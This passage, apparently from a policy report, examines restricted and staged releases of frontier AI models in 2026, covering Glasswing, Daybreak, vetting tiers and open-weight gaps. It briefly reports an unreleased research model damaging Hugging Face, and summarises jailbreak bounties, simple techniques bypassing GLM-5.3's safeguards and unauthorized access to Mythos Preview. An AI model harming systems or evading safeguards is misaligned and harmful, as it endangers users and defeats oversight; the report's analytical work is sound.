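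OpenAI cooperated but said the arrangement should not "become the long-term default". It has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Its own framework allows for trust-based access, so it was objecting to the government's role in choosing the first customers rather than to the principle of choosing them.

Governments can decide which tests a model must pass, as they do for medicines and aircraft, by publishing a standard in advance and applying it to everyone. Picking the 20 companies that may use a model gives officials power over individual businesses, and it is hard to see why they would need that power once a clear standard existed. There was no such standard in June 2026, and a short restriction on a model with unusual hacking ability was defensible as a stopgap. A published standard would answer most of Trahan's criticism but not Stamos's, because officials could still judge a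 model on poor evidence.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting much of this into law. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

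These rules would apply earlier than the June restrictions, which affected finished models. The waiting period covers a company's own use of its model, so it would matter even if the model never reached a customer. It would also give outside testers two or three months, compared with the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed an earlier call by Amodei for a slowdown. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of smaller competitors.

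The charge is partly fair when applied to the testing and assessment rules. Anthropic already does much of this work and can easily afford it, while a new company would have to build the same capacity before it earned anything. The charge applies less well to the waiting period, because the company with the strongest model would have to wait first, and its competitors could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up.

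## Releasing to selected customers first

After a company approves a model for release, it can still choose who gets it first. It may want to learn how people use the model in real work, limit the damage while faults are still turning up, be able to withdraw the model, or give people who defend computer systems time to prepare. A group of customers that suits one of these aims will often be a poor choice for another.

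Some selected customers get the same model as everyone else, but earlier. Others get a version with fewer restrictions, which the public may never be able to use.

### What a limited release is for

Selected customers try a model on a variety of real work, with files, software and habits that a developer's staff would find hard to imitate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback on real tasks from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing the model on 23 April 2026. The payments company Stripe tried Claude Fable 5 early on a codebase of 50 million lines, a size few test environments reach. According to Anthropic, the model made a change across the whole codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

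The first users are usually the developer's own staff. Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to employees on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. OpenAI began with restricted internal use of GPT-6 Astra and modelled its monitoring of customers on the system it had built for staff. Employees are easy to supervise, but many of them are programmers and AI researchers, so their work is a poor guide to what most customers will do.

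To limit harm, a company wants a few customers it can identify, who have good security and will report problems. This is the "trust-based access" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the US government seems to have had the same idea when it approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such customers are unusually careful, which makes them safer but less useful for finding out how everyone else will use the model.

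A company can easily switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but the release is only reversible in practice if customers can manage without the model. When Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a customer that had rebuilt its business around one of them would have suffered much more than one that was still experimenting. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what people have already made with it, such as a working cyberattack or a rival model trained on its answers.

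To give defenders a head start, a developer should first release the model to customers whose software many other people depend on. If these customers fix flaws in their software before attackers get a similar model, everyone who uses it benefits. Sam Altman gave defenders' need for a head start as the reason for releasing Astra despite the remaining uncertainty. eNCA's *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports him saying that society could defend itself against a coming change in cyberattacks only by using such tools quickly. The argument works best in cybersecurity, where a defender can use the model to fix the weakness an attacker would exploit. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can immunize a population within a few weeks.

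Some staged releases have little to do with safety. Anthropic expected such high demand for Fable 5 that it initially planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge separately for it until it had more computing capacity. A delay is therefore evidence of caution only if the company says what it was waiting for.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, is the clearest example of giving selected customers a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model.

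Anthropic's stated reason was the model's hacking ability. In the weeks before the launch, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread soon to people who would not use them responsibly.

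Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the participants and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

These terms made Glasswing a good way to find software flaws, but fifty security teams scanning code would tell Anthropic very little about ordinary use, such as how the model handled a student's essay or a conversation with someone in distress.

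#### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

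Fixing them went much more slowly. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Its progress by 22 May shows where the work piled up:

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported, by its own estimate | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had assessed | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
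| Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic disclosed without a full assessment, at the maintainers' request.)

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they had been told about. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. More patches were certainly coming, since it was still early in the 90 days that the software industry usually allows before disclosing a flaw. But a head start has to last long enough for maintainers to fix the flaws the model finds and for users to install the fixes. A company that ends it when the model starts finding fewer new flaws will probably end it too early.

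#### The June expansion

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company wanted to include industries the first group had covered poorly, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

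Ranking customers by how many people a repair would protect is a sensible way to decide who gets a head start. It would be strange to choose them this way if the aim were to keep the release easy to reverse, since a power company is one of the last places anyone would want to switch off a tool at short notice.

### The same model with different safeguards

Anthropic brought Mythos-level ability to the public on 9 June 2026 by releasing one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable's safeguards, was available only to existing Glasswing partners.

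The difference is Fable 5's safeguard classifiers, which pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. They also check for attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions switched to the older model at any point, so Fable and Mythos were effectively the same product for most people.

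Anthropic can also remove only the safeguards that interfere with a particular customer's work. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version that drops the biology and chemistry classifiers but keeps the cybersecurity ones. A researcher developing a gene therapy doesn't need help breaking into a server, and an attacker who stole that researcher's account would not get that help either.

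#### Early access and special access

GPT-5.5's 200 partners had early access, an advantage that ended when OpenAI released the same model to paying customers. Mythos 5's partners keep their special access for as long as Anthropic thinks the public should not have the less restricted version. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

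Evidence from early access applies fairly directly to the public release because the model is the same, but evidence from special access applies only in part. If Mythos partners had no trouble for a year, that would be an encouraging sign about the underlying model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether Fable's classifiers could resist a determined attacker. Mythos partners also can't report which harmless cybersecurity requests Fable's classifiers would block, because those classifiers don't block the partners' requests.

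Anthropic planned to address part of this problem by introducing its new safeguards with an Opus model first. It could then refine them in public use on a model that would be less dangerous if the safeguards failed.

#### OpenAI's separate cyber model

OpenAI gives cybersecurity defenders special access to its models through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access, which the company introduced on 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

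OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as getting past a login system or chaining several flaws into one attack. This is how often each completed the request:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests because Sol's own training still led it to refuse, so OpenAI had to train another model to answer them. A company that relies on trained refusals has to produce and test a new model to offer a less restricted version, whereas one that relies on classifiers can switch some of them off. OpenAI ran new capability tests on GPT-5.6-Cyber and concluded that it had High but not Critical capability, the same as Sol.

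### Choosing, checking and supervising customers

Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic chose. Its later Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply, and since 6 October 2026 it has had three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules in enough detail to show how special access works in practice:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
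|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

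Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applications for that tier. Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, because most operators need to defend their systems and can do that with Defense Access.

#### Identity and evidence

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants must then show that they do the work they describe. A security testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference.

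Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks should stop most impostors but are less likely to catch a dishonest employee at an honest firm, which is presumably why the two higher tiers also require background checks.

#### Security conditions

A criminal who can't pass these checks may try to steal the account of someone who has. Every organisation in the programme must therefore use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Those that connect their own software to the model must replace their secret access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, even Defense Access requires a login method that resists phishing and no longer allows long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require organisation-controlled devices and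 limits on outgoing network connections.

OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with physical security keys since 1 September. It also advises customers to run security work in isolated environments without access to the open internet, a reasonable precaution after the Hugging Face incident.

Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. Anthropic's software can refuse access if a key lasts too long, but for background checks, the company asks the organisation to confirm that it carries them out.

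#### Permitted uses and monitoring

By default, a member may work only on its own organisation's systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and a new approval for each service. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

To enforce these limits, the company needs to see what customers do. Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days, including those from business customers. It says that it won't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. Keeping the data helps Anthropic spot attacks spread over several requests. Some organisations are exempt from this rule and can keep their exemption for internal work in the verification programme, which leaves a gap in what Anthropic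 can see.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation that connects its own software to the model exceeds its tier's limit on users, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

#### Feedback

Feedback from early customers can also change the next model. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate requests, and OpenAI trained its successor to refuse far fewer. Such feedback is useful, but customers tend to report refusals more than answers that are more dangerous than the policy allows, which they may not notice or may even welcome. A company that adjusted its safeguards only in response to complaints would gradually weaken them, so it also needs staff or automated monitors to look for answers the safeguards should have blocked.

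### Astra, Argon and Carbon

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak got it first. By the next day, the rollout had reached subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a mid-priced plan. Users on the free and cheapest paid plans did not get the model.

Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that OpenAI gave both safety and computing capacity as reasons for releasing the model in stages. Altman called the rollout "messy", and OpenAI compensated paying customers for each day they had to wait. One day was far too short for defenders to find and repair much, or for OpenAI to learn much from them.

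The more important restriction reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of "alpha testers" responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. Fortune reported that OpenAI would not name the others. Daybreak customers had very brief early access to Astra, but OpenAI announced no end to the special access that a few of them received.

On 30 September, Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to selected users and withheld it from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

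Four weeks later, on 28 October, Google gave cyber defenders a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, through its Fairwind Program. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) singled out the model's cybersecurity ability and its skill at long tasks. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The defenders' thirteen-day head start was much more useful than a single day, but slightly shorter than the two weeks that serious flaws took to patch, on average, in Anthropic's open-source work.

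| Model | First selected customers | Who they were | General access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Never planned | None, but 63 to Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Before 23 April 2026 | Nearly 200 early-access partners | 23 April 2026, to paying users | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before 9 June 2026 | Early-access customers such as Stripe | 9 June 2026 | Unknown |
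| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Glasswing partners | None, special access | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Daybreak organisations | From 4 September 2026, to most paying users | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Selected users | Withheld at launch | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | Cyber defenders | 10 November 2026 | 13 |

The first dates are mostly when models were publicly announced, so the real intervals may be longer. For instance, many Glasswing partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April. Google took nine weeks to bring Gemini Ultra to the public in 2023 and 2024, almost exactly the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

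### Deciding when to widen access

On 2 June, Anthropic said it would make Mythos-level ability generally available once it had highly robust safeguards. It said it had "yet to develop" them and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. A week later it launched Fable 5, whose safeguards it described as "robust enough for a general release".

The two statements are less contradictory than they look. In the first, Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but it deliberately gave up precision in the ones it launched. It had also offered outsiders rewards for attacking the classifiers, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to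 develop that it could catch an attacker before the jailbreak was widely used.

Anthropic had not said beforehand how many hours of testing would be enough or what result would delay the launch, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision had been. A company could avoid this by stating its conditions for wider release when the limited release begins. Those conditions should match the purpose of the limited release. They might be the share of serious flaws that partners have patched, if the purpose is to give partners a head start on fixing them, or a number of tasks completed without a serious failure, if the purpose is to learn from real use.

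#### Sharing results without sharing the model

A company can also give more people a model's output while restricting who can instruct it. Since 21 August 2026, businesses have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. A person has to approve each patch.

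This is much safer than open access. But a list of flaws would also help an attacker, so the protection depends partly on customers scanning only code they own.

Tools like this may be the only practical way to reach most defenders soon. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Glasswing had about 200 members, and examining the rest one at a time would take far too long.

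### What a small release can detect

Suppose 200 partners each run 500 tasks with a new model and see no serious failure. The number of partners comes from GPT-5.5, but all the task counts in this example are invented. If every task has the same probability p of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is:

(1 − p)^n

Here n is 100,000, and the chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, or 3 in 100,000. A model that fails this often would still get through one such trial in 20 without a serious failure. If customers then gave it a billion tasks, it would fail seriously about 30,000 times. A billion tasks is plausible, since OpenAI had a billion active users across its products in July 2026.

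The same formula gives the chance of noticing failures of different frequencies:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 100,000 tasks | Chance of seeing at least one | Failures in a billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Almost certain | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 10% | 1,000 |

A trial of this size is therefore very good at finding common faults but unreliable for finding rare ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a fault would do. An error rate of 3 in 100,000 would be excellent if the error were a badly formatted spreadsheet, but alarming if it were a deleted medical record.

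The calculation makes several assumptions, and most of them are optimistic:

- **Partners notice and report every serious failure.** If they catch only one in ten, the rate consistent with a clean trial rises to 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion tasks.
- **Tasks are independent.** One partner may run 500 nearly identical tasks that all succeed or fail together. In the extreme case the company has only 200 separate observations, and the model could be failing for up to about 1.5% of customers.
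- **Later use resembles the trial.** Selected partners are more skilled than most customers and have little reason to attack the model. A trial without failures says almost nothing about what criminals could do with it.
- **The model stays the same.** Retraining it after the trial would weaken the result.

To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence, a company would need about 3 million tasks without a failure, or 15,000 from each of the 200 partners. It could recruit more partners or run the trial longer, but either would reduce some of the benefits of a small, brief release.

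Replaying old conversations, much as OpenAI replayed coding tasks with Astra, can provide a larger sample without exposing anyone to the new model. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed conversations people had with an earlier model and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers, or one in 1,800, might break OpenAI's harassment policy before other safeguards acted. OpenAI warned that such estimates can be significantly biased. They also cover only what people asked the older model, and customers will try new things with a more capable one.

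## What a limited release achieves, and what it costs

Customers given early access in 2026 found a very large number of software flaws, but fixed far fewer before similar hacking abilities became widely available. Companies have published very little about what else they learned from early customers.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's October 2026 announcement that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws had so far received high or critical ratings. Only some partners had supplied figures, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is rough, because the partners that found the most flaws may also have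 been the most willing to report them.

It is harder to say how many flaws the partners fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch their own software, so outsiders can measure only the open-source work, for which Anthropic keeps a public ledger. The available figures cover very different things:

| What the figures cover | Flaws | Fixed |
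|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws disclosed to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| Open-source flaws of all severities reported to maintainers by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 |
| Flaws that Mozilla found in Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Flaws that Glasswing partners found, April to July | At least 129,000 | Unknown |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the open-source record "a staggering failure", comparing 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed in the ledger, or 0.6%. This comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone who could fix them, and the 217 leave out patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. With those patches included, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, which is still low and no better than the 14% of serious flaws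 they had patched by May.

Organisations that can change their own code do much better at fixing flaws. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the difference to these customers repairing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Defenders can therefore fix many flaws without a restricted model.

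Some of the flaws Mythos found would probably have been discovered anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of them by other means. Between early September and early November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waited, the more likely someone else was to find the flaw first, and that person could be an attacker.

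Few of the open-source fixes came before wider release. Anthropic's last published count of fixes before it released Fable 5 on 9 June was the 75 serious flaws in the table. But Fable's classifiers withheld most of its hacking ability from the public, so the more important deadline was late August, when the Chinese company Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities and much weaker safeguards. In early September, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 fixes.

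OpenAI and Google don't seem to have published comparable records for Daybreak and Fairwind, so it is even harder to judge what those programmes achieved.

### What companies learned from early customers

Glasswing's clearest lesson is that checking and fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. At first, Anthropic or an outside security firm confirmed most flaws before reporting them. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that by October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had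 asked for everything in bulk.

Reports of security flaws gave software maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 of them and found that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were of low severity. In late October, the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because it was receiving so many reports from all sources.

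The team at Cloudflare, one of the early Glasswing partners, thought that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. But Cloudflare has far more staff and computing power to filter a model's findings than a volunteer project like curl, so a developer that listened only to Cloudflare would have expected the scanner to work much better for curl than it did.

Wider use also showed that the model tended to overrate the severity of flaws. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers decide what to fix first partly by severity, so inflated ratings can delay more urgent work. Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers consider its ratings too high.

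Much less is known about faults in ordinary use. OpenAI collected feedback from its early partners on GPT-5.5, and Anthropic publicised Stripe's success with Fable 5, but neither company seems to have published a list of the faults that partners reported and the changes it made in response. The best-documented change is that OpenAI trained its cyber models to refuse fewer legitimate requests after researchers complained. Without more examples, outsiders can't tell whether early access led to important fixes or mainly produced testimonials.

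### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A small group of people outside Glasswing got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They communicated through a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and found the model by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

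Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group worked out the address from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had been using Mythos Preview ever since and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

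Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems. These statements don't show whether Anthropic had noticed the intruders before journalists asked about them.

The group seems to have done little harm, but a criminal group could have gained access the same way. The weak point was a supplier, so even perfect vetting of Glasswing's customers would not have prevented the breach. A developer has to secure every place where the model runs and watch for unauthorized users.

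Adding customers also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the increase from 50 to 200 roughly matches Glasswing's growth between April and June.

Developers can detect some misuse by keeping customers' conversations, but organisations that handle confidential data may refuse to allow this. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that in September Anthropic introduced a system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data. This should help Anthropic monitor customers it otherwise couldn't, though investigators who discovered an attack later would have few records to examine.

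Restricting customer access does not limit how a model is used inside the company. An unreleased research model did most of the damage to Hugging Face, and no choice of customers could have prevented that. A developer needs to isolate and monitor a dangerous model from the start of training.

### Faults found after general release

Outside testers have found serious faults in products that were already public, such as the flaws that let US government testers take control of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI fixed these flaws within one business day because it ran the product on its own systems.

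GLM-5.3 also had a limited release, but its faults are much harder to repair. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the model's weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its protections. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, these protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks.

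The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned out to be weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch AI, a research group, had a similar experience. It used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks on web browsers, describing the task as a security exercise, and no safeguard stopped the work.

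Z.ai gave a few security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, which was very little testing. The company can improve its next model, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. A developer planning to publish a model's weights therefore needs stronger evidence from its limited release than one that can still repair or withdraw the model.

A weak safeguard doesn't necessarily lead to a disaster. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) summarises an argument by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the case for banning open models had weakened, because nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and the victim of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

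### How long a head start can last

Once an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matches a restricted one, attackers no longer need access to the restricted model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, describes the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. AISI measured this gap with short hacking tasks and with simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

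CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated the gap separately for the US government, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did so for Epoch AI using an index of cyber capability:

| Who compared the models | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
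| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 5 months |

The last two rows differ although they concern the same open model. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, so Z.ai had almost caught up on that test. Barry's index places GLM-5.3 lower, roughly where the best closed models were before Mythos Preview. A cautious developer would plan for the shorter gap, because attackers need an open model to catch up only in the skills they intend to use.

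The gap in overall ability may be smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The cybersecurity gap matters more for defenders' head start, but the overall figures suggest that this head start could shrink. AISI had already seen the cybersecurity gap narrow from 6–10 months for models released in 2025.

Even five months is a short time for repairing software. The roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had about 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights were due, less than the usual 90 days between reporting a flaw and disclosing it. Admitting them in April would have given them two more months but also created more opportunities for a leak.

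*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight models have largely settled who should have access. This is probably true of Mythos Preview now that GLM-5.3 is available, because restricting the older model would mainly inconvenience defenders. It is less true of newer models that are still well ahead of the open ones. Companies can keep restricting their newest models, but each restriction will probably be outdated within months.

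### Fixes that help attackers

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish code changes before shipping them to users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 the new fixes and asked it to attack the version people were still using.

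The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's computer. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. Building the test environment and running earlier experiments brought the total above $100,000. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success.

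The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Unless newer code had introduced the flaw, Mozilla had missed it despite a good record of fixing flaws and early access to Mythos Preview, which it had been using since the spring.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is still slower than GLM-5.3's attacks. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, but this is difficult for open-source projects that normally work in public. Glasswing could temporarily make some attacks easier if it produced thousands of fixes and users were slow to install them.

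### Who benefits and who is left out

When Microsoft fixes Windows, everyone who uses it benefits, including Microsoft's competitors. Other advantages of early access stay with the selected firm. Mythos Preview helped one Glasswing bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, while the bank's competitors had no such help. A security company left out of the programme might also lose business to one that could offer Mythos-assisted tests.

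Sharing tools reduces this advantage. Cisco published a specification for a security testing system similar to its own, and Anthropic offered qualifying customers' security teams the instructions and software its partners had developed. Customers could use these tools with public models, but the tools did not give them access to Mythos.

Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. This argument suits Z.ai's business, but the problem is real. Anthropic acknowledged that millions of organisations and developers were vulnerable to cyberattacks, far more than Glasswing could include.

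Anthropic's three tiers of access, introduced in October, let many more defenders apply, but small ones still get less access. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated cyberattack tasks. The safeguards blocked 46 of them under Defense Access, the only tier open to individuals. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access is meant to block attacks, so an independent tester whose legitimate job is to simulate them will find it much less useful than a large firm's Red Team account.

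Defenders outside the United States also worry about being denied access or losing it. Glasswing's expansion reached more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world, and in June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign hospital might reasonably prefer a weaker model on its own computers, because it could keep its data private and no company or government could switch the model off. An attacker running such a model would have the same advantages.

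### Whether scarcity is marketing

Calling a model too dangerous for the public also makes it sound impressive. VulnCheck wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign". By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic's work. These made up about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them.

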